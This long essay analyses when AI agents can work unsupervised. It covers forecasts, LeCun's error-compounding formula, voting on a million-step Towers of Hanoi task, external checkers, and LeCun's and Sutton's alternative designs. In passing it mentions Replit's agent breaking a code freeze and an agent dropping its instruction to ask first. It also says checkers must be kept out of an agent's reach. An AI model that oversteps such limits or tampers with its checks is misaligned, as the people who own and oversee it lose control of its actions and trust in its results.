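Whether the intern would satisfy Karpathy depends on which part of his standard one applies. His test was when an employer would prefer the agent to a person. A year later, nearly all the OpenAI researchers polled preferred the company's newest model to a mid-career engineer with older AI, so the agent passed for that group. But the agents finished fewer than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks without help that October, and an employer would not let an intern who needed help that often do much unsupervised. The Automated Coder is further off. It is defined as an AI that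 a company would give up all its engineers to keep, and OpenAI's median respondent would give up only 40 percent of their team for three months.

OpenAI's plan also differs from the *AI 2027* team's November forecast. The team expects a system better than the best human researchers in 2027, while OpenAI, which is building one of the leading candidates, aims for a supervised researcher in early 2028. This is weak evidence against the forecast, because OpenAI may have chosen a goal it could be sure of reaching.

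Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, scored 18 months of AI predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). He found that the general public and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94 percent by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined 90 billion dollars in annual revenue by the end of the year, and by Todd's count the two companies had reached 100 billion by July.

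These results favour *AI 2027* on pace, and its authors' estimate that reality ran at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's speed puts them in much the same position as Todd's company leaders. The results are weaker evidence that agents can work unsupervised, because software can check an answer on FrontierMath and customers will pay billions for agents whose work they review themselves. The closest thing to a test of reliability is the work inside OpenAI. Naam finds that the original scenario overstated the length of task agents can complete there 80 percent of the time (the 80 percent horizon) by more than 100-fold, though his figure compares a benchmark scale with real work. On METR's benchmark, the 4.5-month doubling that Lifland and Jurkovic assumed would have taken the 80 percent horizon from 15 minutes to about 5.4 hours by November 2026. METR's results imply between 4.1 and 8.7 hours.

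### Where the eight years come from

The eight years between 2027 and 2035 can be roughly divided. Lifland's median was 2030, three years later than the scenario's date. FutureSearch's forecasters used the same definition of a superhuman coder and the same 80 percent success rate but arrived at 2033, so those three additional years can only come from pace and how much messy work remains. That leaves two years, from 2033 to 2035, for Karpathy's broader definition and higher standard of reliability.

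Two years is very little time to raise the success rate and also develop computer use, memory and the rest of an employee's job. If time horizons at all success rates keep doubling every 3.6 months, going from 80 to 99 percent success on tasks of the same length would take between 16 and 27 months, depending on the curve. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, predicts a similarly large penalty for higher reliability. Its predicted time horizon at 90 percent reliability is hours or days instead of months, even for software that is easy to check and needs no new ideas. Raising the success rate could therefore take the whole two years, leaving no time for the other work. Karpathy's decade, which Fortune reported as a blow to the industry, looks no slower than the professional forecasters' estimate after accounting for the difference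 in what they were forecasting.

The pace of progress also affects how many years the definition adds. In the *AI 2027* scenario, full automation of coding leads to superintelligence within a year because the automated coders speed up all other research. Requiring an agent that can do an employee's job, rather than only a coder's, then adds months. If Karpathy is right that progress continues at about its usual rate, each missing ability adds years of work.

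The speedup at Anthropic suggests a date between the two forecasts. One of Karpathy's ten years had passed by the autumn of 2026. If work went 1.7 times as fast from then on, the remaining nine years would take a little over five, and his AI employee would arrive in early 2032. The date would be earlier if AI's contribution kept growing, as *AI 2027* predicts. It would be later if the speedup applied mainly to abilities that benchmarks measure, and METR measured it with an index of benchmark scores. On the real tasks that OpenAI recorded between June and October, the 80 percent horizon grew far more slowly.

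## Whether errors must compound: a mathematical argument and a million-step test

The *AI 2027* team and Karpathy both expect agents built on language models to become dependable, though they disagree about how soon. Two mathematical arguments suggest that more time will not be enough to make them so. LeCun argues that small errors accumulate until any long task fails. Varin Sikka, a Stanford student, and his father Vishal, a software executive, argue that some tasks need more computing than a language model can do. The main evidence on the other side is an experiment in which a small, cheap model made more than a million moves in a puzzle without a mistake.

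### LeCun's formula

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next. LeCun (2023), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a talk at MIT, pictured all possible texts as a tree that contains a much smaller tree of correct answers. Let *e* be the probability that any one token takes the text out of the smaller tree. The probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is then

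(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

With an error rate of 0.1 percent, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37 percent chance of being correct (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). At 10,000 tokens the chance is about one in 22,000. Better training lowers the error rate, but the chance of a correct answer still falls exponentially with length. Halving the error rate only doubles the length at which half the answers are still correct, from about 690 tokens to about 1,390. For 99 percent of 10,000-token answers to be correct, the model could go wrong on only one token in a million. LeCun concluded that the problem was "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

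This is the curve that Ord first proposed for agents, with tokens in place of hours. Ord dropped it when METR's data showed that the hazard rate falls as a task goes on, so at least one of the formula's assumptions must be wrong for agents.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, names three assumptions behind the compounding argument: the error rate is the same at every token, errors are independent of each other, and no error can be repaired. LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption" in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. Suppose a model makes one mistake per 1,000 tokens on average, but its mistakes always come ten at a time. About 90 percent of its 1,000-token answers would then be flawless, compared with 37 percent if errors were independent. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that LeCun's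 bound is tight only when errors are independent, which is unlikely for a model that keeps rereading its own output.

Dependence between steps can also increase the number of mistakes. In a simple model in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), each mistake left in the text raises the chance of failure at every later step. If the basic failure rate is 0.1 percent and each earlier mistake adds 0.2 percentage points, the expected number of mistakes in 1,000 steps rises from one to about three. The chance of a flawless run stays at 37 percent, because the failure rate rises only after a mistake, but the other runs have more mistakes to repair on average.

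### Mistakes that can be repaired

Whether a model can repair its mistakes matters more than whether they are independent. Miranda suggests replacing LeCun's formula with a model that has two states, on track and off track. At each step the agent leaves the track with probability *e* and returns to it with probability *r*. In the long run, departures and returns balance, so the share of time on track is

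*r* / (*e* + *r*).

With *e* at 0.1 percent and *r* at 10 percent, the agent is on track 99 percent of the time, whether the task has 1,000 steps or a million. If *r* is only 1 percent, it is on track 91 percent of the time. LeCun's exponential decline occurs only when *r* is zero.

LeCun's supporters have a good argument that *r* will be small. In the forum debate in *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, one of them points out that a model trained to imitate human writing has seen few texts containing its own kind of mistakes. If it wrongly writes that a chess queen was captured, it continues its analysis as if the queen were gone, and each further sentence moves it further from its training data.

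A critic in the same debate answers that models can revise wrong answers partway through their reasoning, so the chance of error can fall as the text gets longer. Training has also moved beyond imitation, and reinforcement learning gives a model practice at continuing from its own mistakes. Recovery is still far from certain, particularly in small models. In the puzzle experiment described below, one response misread the position early on, repeatedly contradicted itself and reached its 2,048-token limit before finishing an answer.

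Mistakes are also easiest to repair while they are still only text. A wrong sentence in an agent's notes does no harm once the agent corrects it, but the agent can't reverse a payment by writing more text. LeCun's formula is therefore most accurate for a chain of irreversible actions that nobody checks.

### Tasks too large to compute

In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) count a model's operations rather than its errors. A *transformer*, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, compares every token of its input with the others. For an input of *N* tokens, this takes roughly *N*² × *d* operations, where *d* is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. The difficulty of the question doesn't change the count. One small Llama model performed 109,243,372,873 operations on any 17-token prompt, whether it asked about renewable energy or contained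 an algebra problem.

Their theorem is that if a prompt contains a task of size *n* whose computation grows as *n*³ or faster, the model "will unavoidably hallucinate". The proof uses the time hierarchy theorem, a 1965 result by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns that a large enough increase in computing time always makes some new problems solvable. Sikka and Sikka add that one agent often can't check another's work either. For example, an agent would have to examine about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes to confirm that a route through 20 cities is the shortest by comparing it with every alternative.

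The central idea is sound, because no machine can finish a computation that needs more operations than it performs. But the hierarchy theorem proves only that such problems exist, not that any particular job is one. Sikka and Sikka use matrix multiplication as an example because the schoolbook method takes *n*³ steps, but mathematicians have known faster methods since 1969. The limit also does not affect small tasks. If *d* is 3,000, a task needing *n*³ steps cannot exceed *N*² × *d* until *n* is above 3,000. A refund involves one order, a date, a price and a policy, so an agent that gets it wrong is not failing for lack of computing power.

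The limit also applies to a single token, but a model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers runs its network 10,000 times. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that transformers without intermediate reasoning can solve only a narrow class of problems. It also reports that unlimited reasoning lets them imitate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) shows that the number of tokens needed grows only in proportion to the number of steps the machine takes. These theorems show that there is no fixed limit on what the architecture can compute. But they are about transformers that mathematicians design for the purpose, so they don't show that training will produce a model that uses the architecture well.

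Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning closes the gap. They say that each step still has the same limited power, which is true but does not limit what many steps can do together. Their better objection is that reasoning budgets are far too small for many complex tasks. If the number of steps a task needs doubles with each added item, it will soon exceed any budget.

An agent with tools can avoid much of this by writing a program. A standard method from the 1960s finds the shortest route through 20 cities in about 420 million operations, which a laptop completes in seconds. With thousands of cities, it can be impossible for any software to prove that a route is the shortest, but a human planner would do no better, so this limit is no reason to keep a person in charge of the task.

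Futurism's *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds* quotes Vishal Sikka as saying of language models that "there is no way they can be reliable", but also that components built around a model can overcome its limits. The headline leaves out the second point. *The ceiling problem*, a column in the Financial Express, raises a more practical worry, that a model that can't detect when it has reached its limit may fail to use a tool when it needs one. An owner can partly avoid this by taking the decision away from the model. If the harness sends every delivery schedule to a route-planning program, the model doesn't have to detect that the problem is too big for it.

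### A million moves without a mistake

Sikka and Sikka cite a study by Apple researchers as evidence that reasoning models fail on complex problems. The study used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a stopover. Only one disk may move at a time, and no disk may sit on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *D* disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves. Leading models did well with up to five or six disks, and then their success rate fell to zero.

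Four months after the Sikkas' paper, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) reported a perfect solution for 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Most of the researchers were at the AI lab of the technology company Cognizant. They used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason at length before answering, and changed how the work was organised.

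They gave each move to a fresh copy of the model. The copy received the rules, a strategy that gives the right move in any position, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It had to return one move and the resulting position. No copy saw the earlier history, so a confused passage in one response could not mislead the next copy.

They also discarded suspicious answers. If a response ran beyond 750 tokens or broke the required format, the software asked again. In earlier trials, responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10 percent of the time, compared with about 0.1 percent for shorter ones.

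Finally, several copies voted on every move. The software kept collecting answers until one had *k* more votes than any other. Let *p* be the chance that a single vote is correct, and suppose that all the wrong votes go to one rival, which is the worst case. Any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer *k* ahead has a mirror image in which right and wrong votes change places. The original has *k* more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image. The chance that the right answer wins is therefore

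1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

With *p* = 0.999 and *k* = 3, the fraction (1 − *p*)/*p* is 0.001001. The chance of choosing a wrong move is the cube of that fraction, about one in a billion. Over 1,048,575 moves, the chance of any mistake is about 0.1 percent. The table shows the effect of other leads on the same puzzle.

| Lead needed (*k*) | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of a perfect solution | Votes per move |
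|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 1,000 | Effectively zero | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 35% | About 2 |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 99.9% | About 3 |
| 4 | 1 in a trillion | 99.9999% | About 4 |

Each extra vote in the required lead makes a wrong move 1,000 times rarer and takes only one more call to the model. Improving reliability this way takes far less work than in Karpathy's march of nines. A longer task needs only a slightly larger lead, because *k* grows with the logarithm of the number of steps.

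This depends on the steps being small. If each copy had to produce 10,000 moves per response at 99.9 percent accuracy per move, only one response in 22,000 would be entirely correct, and the software would have to collect tens of thousands of responses to find matching ones.

### Where voting carries over

The method needs someone to know the steps in advance. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy because they wanted to test whether models could carry out a plan, not make one. They acknowledge that ordinary code can solve the puzzle. More generally, when people can specify every step of a job exactly, they can often write a program for it, which would be cheaper than a million rounds of voting. The method is most useful for jobs made of simple steps that need some understanding of language, such as finding the invoice number in a supplier's email.

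The researchers have begun to automate the planning. In a small test, agents split multiplication problems into parts and voted on both the splits and the answers. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95 percent of those with two six-digit numbers. Multiplication has an agreed method, though, and the smallest steps of a research project are much harder to identify.

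Voting also requires that copies of the model rarely make the same error. The calculation in the table assumes that votes are independent, and for most moves this was close to true. When the researchers ran the model twice on 10,000 random moves, it got no move wrong both times. But on move 10,241, several copies misread the list of disks on one peg and took the bottom disk for the top one. Two groups of them made the same illegal move but wrote down different resulting positions, so their votes counted as different answers. The right answer won after 18 votes, and the split may have helped.

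If the model usually gets a particular step wrong, voting makes the wrong answer nearly certain. If one step in 100,000 were like this, a million-step task would have about ten of them and would almost certainly fail, however many copies of the model voted.

Shared errors seem to be much more common in realistic work. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), voting improved agents' results on multi-step tasks by at most two percentage points, because an early wrong action tended to lead to the same wrong answer. All the runs agreed on the mistake in 61 percent of the Claude agent's errors and 25 percent of the errors of an agent based on Llama, Meta's open model.

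Using several models helps less than one might expect because they often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. The best single model scored 90.5 percent. A majority vote of 15 models scored only 84.3 percent, even though at least one model had the right answer on 98.4 percent of the questions.

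*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula that shows why adding voters stops helping. If *ρ* is the average correlation between voters, *N* of them carry as much information as *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, 15 voters are equivalent to about four independent ones, and adding more never raises that above five.

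Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the more accurate two models are, the more their errors overlap. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that the same models' wrong answers coincided more often with reasoning mode on than off, which makes agreement between runs weaker evidence that an answer is right. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), which also combines small steps with voting, however, assumes that errors are independent and do not converge on one wrong answer, partly because each run uses a different random seed.

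If an agent gets 99 percent of the 50,000-dollar payments right and its errors are independent, voting until one answer leads by three votes would cut its error rate to about one in a million, far below the break-even rate of 0.01 percent. But if 61 percent of its errors were the same in every run, voting would leave it wrong on at least 0.61 percent of payments. The average loss would be at least 305 dollars per payment, and the owner would still need the reviewer.

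Disagreement between runs is still a useful warning sign. In the same study of agents, answering only when all three runs agreed raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points for three of the four models, but they then answered only 54 to 62 percent of tasks. A business could send the rest to people. But all three runs gave the same wrong answer on 5.5 to 10 percent of tasks. That is above the refund desk's break-even rate of 2.5 percent, so an agent with this pattern would need a reviewer even when its runs agreed.

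Voting also needs a way to compare answers. This is easy for Hanoi moves, because two copies that choose the same move write the same thing, and nearly as easy for payments, because software can match the account and the amount. It is harder for contracts, because two good drafts may share hardly a sentence. Meyerson and colleagues suggest having a language model decide whether two answers mean the same thing, but then the vote is only as reliable as that model's judgement.

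### Checkers outside the model

Voting uses a model's own answers as evidence. A checker outside the model can be much stronger, and the best example comes from mathematics. Lean is a *proof checker*, a program that reads a proof written in a formal language and checks whether every step follows from the rules of logic. An invalid step fails the check no matter how unreliable the author is. Lean would have rejected a proof with a sign error like the one that made OpenAI withdraw three manuscripts in October.

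With a checker for every step, an agent can discard a failed step and try again. An agent that is right 99.9 percent of the time would then finish LeCun's 1,000-step task after about 1,001 attempts on average, instead of failing 63 percent of the time. Unlike voting, a checker also works when the agent is usually wrong. If only one attempt in 100 produces a valid proof, 500 attempts have a 99.3 percent chance of producing at least one, and the checker identifies it. Errors therefore use more computing time but don't make the result less trustworthy. This is why people could depend on the machine-checked mathematics that AI systems produced in 2026, even though those systems still made mistakes. A person still has to read the theorem, because Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended.

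On the podcast, LeCun called generating many answers and selecting the best "incredibly wasteful", and proposed searching among abstract representations of an answer before putting it into words. Objecting to the amount of computation is much weaker than saying that the problem can't be fixed, and the Hanoi solution needed only about three votes per move. LeCun also expected systems that plan their answers to look very different from language models that write one token after another, but the reasoning models that followed still write one token at a time.

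Most checkers are weaker than Lean, and a weak one can mislead when an agent keeps trying until something passes. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt is right and *a* the chance that the checker accepts a wrong one. If the checker accepts every right answer, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

(1 − *p*)*a* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*a*).

Suppose the checker lets through 1 percent of wrong answers. If the agent is right 90 percent of the time, only about 0.1 percent of the accepted answers are wrong. If the agent is right 1 percent of the time, about half of the accepted answers are wrong. The same software tests can therefore be good enough for routine code but poor evidence that a difficult program is correct when it took hundreds of attempts. The checker must also be out of the agent's reach, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

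Many office jobs have partial checkers. A payment system can refuse to pay an account that is not on file, or an amount that does not match the purchase order. These rules catch some of the mistakes that copies of a model share, because they do not depend on the model's reading of the invoice. They do not catch a payment for goods that never arrived if all the paperwork matches.

A research plan or a piece of legal advice has no such test, so developers often ask other models to judge it. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that these judges share errors too, and that judges from different companies agree on mistakes about as much as judges from the same one. Debate between agents has a similar weakness. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) bases its main theory on agents that certify each other's claims soundly, and excludes debate because an agent's message can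 be persuasive and confidently wrong. For this kind of work, an independent check usually still means a person who knows the subject and has time to think it through.

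## The case for a different kind of system: LeCun and Sutton

Voting and outside checkers make an agent more dependable by adding parts around a language model. Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton want to replace the model itself. LeCun proposes a system that predicts what its actions will do and plans with those predictions. Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, proposes a system that keeps learning from the results of its own actions. Both write mostly about intelligence in general, so applying their arguments to an agent that issues refunds takes some care.

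### Planning with a world model

LeCun (2022), a position paper, proposes a design centred on a *world model*, which takes the present state of the world and an action the system might take, and predicts the state that would follow. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun explained to James Manyika of Google that a person specifies the state they want, and an optimisation procedure searches for the actions whose predicted result comes closest to it. In Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, the world model is one of six modules. The others include an actor that proposes actions, a cost module that scores the predicted states, and a configurator that prepares the other modules for each task.

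The search can also have limits, which LeCun calls guardrails. A payment agent built this way might have the goal of paying a supplier what it is owed and a rule against sending money to accounts not on file. The agent would predict the result of each possible transfer and reject any that broke the rule before sending anything. A language-model agent can read the same rule and still break it, as Replit's agent broke the code freeze.

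Planning with a world model is the search among abstract representations that LeCun prefers to generating many written answers and picking the best.

### How the architecture learns

LeCun's argument for abstraction starts from a difference between text and video. A language model can give a probability to every possible next word, because the number of words is finite. No model can usefully do that for every possible next frame of a video, and much of each frame is unpredictable. LeCun compares abstraction to the gas law, which predicts pressure from temperature and ignores the positions of individual molecules.

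His *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA) applies the idea with two neural networks that learn together. The encoder, *E*, turns a piece of video into a list of numbers called a representation. The predictor, *P*, sees the representation of the visible part of a video, *x*, and guesses the representation of a hidden part, *y*. Training adjusts the networks to shrink the gap between

*P*(*E*(*x*)) and *E*(*y*).

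Details that can't be predicted, such as the exact position of each blade of grass, only widen the gap, so the encoder learns to leave them out. But if the encoder gave every video the same representation, the gap would be zero and the system would have learned nothing, a failure called *collapse*. Developers prevent this in several ways, such as computing the target, *E*(*y*), with a slowly updated copy of the encoder, so that the two networks can't both end up giving every video the same representation.

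### V-JEPA 2 and the robot arms

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on real robots. The team, which was mostly at Meta and included LeCun, trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of robot arm recordings to learn how each movement changes the scene.

A person gives the robot a task by supplying a photograph of the finished result. The planner samples 800 possible movements, predicts the representation each would lead to, and keeps those closest to the representation of the photograph. It samples again around those, and repeats this for ten rounds. The arm then makes one movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the planner starts again. Choosing each movement took 16 seconds.

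The team ran ten trials of each task in each of two labs, neither of which appeared in the training data. They compared the system with Octo, a robot-control model that learns by copying demonstrations.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
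| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

This is good evidence that planning with predictions can beat imitation in unfamiliar surroundings. Abstraction also helped. Cosmos, which predicts the video itself, took four minutes per movement even with a tenth as many candidates, and never completed a pick-and-place task.

But the robot was far from reliable enough to leave alone. With 16 successes in 20 trials, the true success rate for the cup could be anywhere from about 56 to 94 percent. The team also helped the robot with pick-and-place by supplying two extra photographs of intermediate stages. That may be why it placed the box more often than it grasped the box in a separate test with one photograph.

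Assran and colleagues report that errors accumulate as the model predicts further ahead, a problem that resembles the one LeCun himself criticizes in language models. The robot limits these errors by looking again after every movement. A language-model agent does something similar when it reads the result of each tool call.

### What LeCun's company has published

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence), which raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said the company was starting with fundamental research and would not release a product in three months. According to a statement quoted in Conffab's *AMI Labs real world real intelligence*, the company aims at uses such as industrial control and healthcare, where "reliability,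 controllability, and safety really matter".

Two papers from October 2026 address weaknesses of V-JEPA 2. Long plans are hard partly because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. A robot with four possible moves at each step has 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, possible 16-step plans. Suppose instead that a higher level of the system first chose four waypoints, with four options for each, and a lower level then found the four moves leading to each waypoint. The system would compare 256 routes and then 4 × 256 sequences of moves, or 1,280 possibilities in all.

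Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026), in *H-JEPA*, built a system of this kind, in which each level predicts further ahead than the one below and keeps less detail. With three levels, a four-legged robot in a simulated maze reached its goal 73 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent with one level, and planning took less computing. Most of the gain depended on each level having its own representation, since a version whose levels all shared one succeeded only about half as often. On a simulated block-pushing task, three levels did worse than two, probably because the recordings were too short to train the top level well. The team also tested the system's predictions against recordings of real robots, but did not use it to control one.

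*RoboJEPA* (2026) scaled the predictor from 22 million to 8 billion parameters. Prediction error fell along a regular curve as training compute increased, and the system succeeded more often on a real robot. Language model developers relied on similar curves when they decided to build larger models. RoboJEPA still works from a single photograph of the goal and uses no text.

French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026), a newsletter that tracks the company, lists other recent papers on driving and financial data, but none that tests an agent on office work. The architecture may be at a disadvantage there because it tends to drop details that are hard to predict. At H-JEPA's higher levels, the robot's leg positions faded and its place in the maze remained, which is what a planner needs for that task. In office work, the last digit of an account number is as hard to predict as a blade of grass,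 but it determines who gets the money. A developer could train an encoder to keep such details, but the argument for abstraction is weakest for work made of words and numbers, where LeCun agrees that predicting every item is feasible.

### Sutton's argument from experience

Sutton makes his case in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), an essay written with David Silver, who led the work on the game-playing program AlphaGo. They predict agents with superhuman abilities that learn "predominantly from experience". Each has since founded a company to pursue the idea. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, reportedly raised about a billion dollars (*Learning from experience*, 2026).

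In September 2025 Sutton argued the point in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*Richard Sutton*). He said that language models learn to imitate what people wrote in a given situation, so they can predict what a person would say but not what would happen. Patel replied that you can ask a model how a user will respond. Sutton said the model's answer is not a prediction in any substantive sense, because the model will not change if the user responds differently.

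He also said that language models have no goal. Patel suggested that their goal is to predict the next token, but Sutton answered that predicting tokens does not influence the tokens. In his view, without a goal in the world, no action is better than another, so the model gets no feedback on its actions during ordinary use.

Sutton's alternative learns from a continuous stream of actions, observations and rewards. Its *value function* estimates how well things are going. Suppose a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 50 percent, takes a piece, and raises the estimate to 60 percent. The ten-point rise serves as a reward for the capture, so the program can learn from the move before the game ends. Sutton thinks the same method could guide someone through a ten-year project.

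Sutton's agent also needs a model that predicts the results of its actions, so he and LeCun want some of the same machinery. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), Sutton suggested that no system had yet learned such a model and then planned with it, but V-JEPA 2 had already done so. Javed, who founded the company Oak Lab with Sutton, added the qualification that no system had done it with abstractions it discovered itself. H-JEPA comes close to that, since it learns what information each level should keep, although its designers set how far ahead each level looks. Neither system keeps learning while it works, so LeCun's research does not yet answer Sutton's main complaint.

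### Continual learning and the cost of forgetting

A language model stores what it has learned in its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers normally stop changing the weights at release. During a job, anything new goes into the model's context, the text it reads before each response, and the model loses it when the job ends unless other software saves it. *Continual learning* is the ability to keep learning from experience after deployment, as a new employee does. It was also on Karpathy's list of missing abilities.

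Sutton thinks it is essential because of the "big world hypothesis", the idea that the world is far too large for developers to teach an agent everything in advance. People become useful at work by learning about their particular clients and company.

The refund desk shows why this affects supervision. Suppose a shop has 50 unwritten exceptions to its refund policy, each of which applies to one refund in 1,000, and a new worker gets each exception wrong until someone corrects it. The worker starts with a 5 percent failure rate. If the worker remembers every correction, the failure rate after *n* reviewed refunds is about

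5% × 0.999ⁿ.

An agent that learns from corrections falls below the break-even error rate of 2.5 percent after about 700 refunds, and the owner can stop paying for review. If the agent forgets every correction, its error rate stays at 5 percent. Its mistakes would cost an average of 10 dollars a refund without review, so the 5-dollar review remains worthwhile.

Developers can't simply keep training the model on each correction, because changing the weights to fit a new example damages what they stored before. This problem is called *catastrophic forgetting*, and Sutton considers it "totally curable". He would give each weight its own learning speed, very slow for most of them, and keep adding new random units to the network to hold new knowledge. Javed thinks developers would have to train a new model from scratch with these methods. Their company hopes to show within a couple of years that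 this works.

Fixed weights do have an advantage for unsupervised work, because the agent doing the job is the one that passed the test. The 119 clean refunds are evidence about an agent that stays the same. If it learned from every customer, somebody who talked it into one improper refund might teach it to grant more. Sutton sees this danger too, and told Patel that an agent could "lose [its] mind" by absorbing what other copies had learned. A shop with a learning agent would need to keep auditing it after the approval stage ended.

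### Replies from the language-model side

The most direct reply is that language models no longer learn only by imitation. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* notes that reinforcement learning, Sutton's own field, is used to train the recent "reasoning" models. Patel pointed out that a language model had won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and seemed to have the goal of getting problems right. He thinks imitation gives a model a good enough starting point for reinforcement learning to improve on.

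Sutton answered that mathematics is an exception because its rules are known and finding a proof is like planning, whereas the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned. He also argued that researchers who start from human knowledge become attached to it, and that methods relying on experience and computing power have always overtaken theirs, a pattern he calls the "bitter lesson".

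Results since that interview, including the FrontierMath scores, the machine-checked proofs and the growth in METR's time horizons, favour Patel on the narrow question of whether reinforcement learning on top of language models is productive. The time horizons are measured largely on software tasks, and software is a harder case for Sutton's position than mathematics because an agent often has to run a program to find out what it does. By 2026 Sutton was calling language models "an amazing scientific breakthrough" and about a quarter of intelligence.

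His broader point still holds, because the weakness METR found in open-ended work is roughly what one would expect if imitation does not teach judgement and reinforcement learning works only where success can be clearly measured.

A commenter on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* replies to the continual learning argument that the model doesn't have to learn if the system around it does. At the refund desk, the harness could save each correction in a file and include that file in the context for every refund. Fifty exceptions fit on a couple of pages, so the agent's failure rate would fall as fast as the employee's, provided the agent reads and follows the notes. That condition can fail, as it did when Summer Yue's agent lost its instruction to ask first.

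Notes work less well for skills that nobody can write down. Javed gives the example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are and at first can't walk. Over two or three years they learn to walk again by watching their feet, and written instructions would not have replaced that practice.

Developers can also update the weights in batches. The company behind the programming tool Cursor trains its autocomplete model on pooled data from many users, which limits the forgetting. Javed accepts that this is continual learning but considers it inefficient, because a user who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with everyone else's data.

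### Sutskever's middle position

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, stands between the two sides. He told Patel in November 2025 that models generalise much worse than people do. He thought that training with 100 times more computing power would make a difference but would not transform what models can do, and that the field was returning to an age of research.

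He compared today's models to a student who practises for programming contests for 10,000 hours. Another student who practises for 100 hours and also does well will probably have the better career. Reinforcement learning produces models like the first student when developers choose training tasks that resemble the benchmarks. This would explain how an agent can score highly on tests and still, in his example, introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first while fixing the second.

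Sutton gives a similar diagnosis. He told Patel that nothing in the standard training method makes a network generalise well, and that when one does, it is because researchers adjusted it until it did. Patel countered that coding agents were choosing better designs for open-ended programs, which have many workable solutions.

Poor generalisation matters most when work varies. The Princeton group's rewording test fits this, since casual wording did more harm on open-ended questions than on airline requests. A business that gets similar requests can measure its agent's failure rate on them directly, and doesn't need to know how the agent would handle a different job.

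### General intelligence and bounded work

LeCun distinguishes between how useful language models can become and whether they will lead to human-level intelligence. In July 2026 he was still calling them a dead end, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. But he had told Wired that they were "becoming really good at generating code" and would probably become more useful in many applications, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. He denied that this would lead to human-level intelligence.

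One of his criticisms does apply to bounded work. He says developers train models to answer common questions well, but there is always a long tail of unusual questions that a model may answer with nonsense. Suppose 1 percent of refund requests are unusual and the agent gets half of those wrong. Its failure rate from this cause is 0.5 percent, well below the refund desk's break-even rate. The same failure rate on the 50,000-dollar payments would lose an average of 250 dollars per payment, so the long tail is a reason to keep a reviewer on payments but not on refunds.

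Sutton's point about goals matters less for a refund desk, because the owner supplies the goal and can check whether the agent met it. His point about learning matters more the more a job depends on unwritten local knowledge. It is therefore a strong objection to an agent meant to replace an employee, but a weak one to an agent with a short list of permitted actions.

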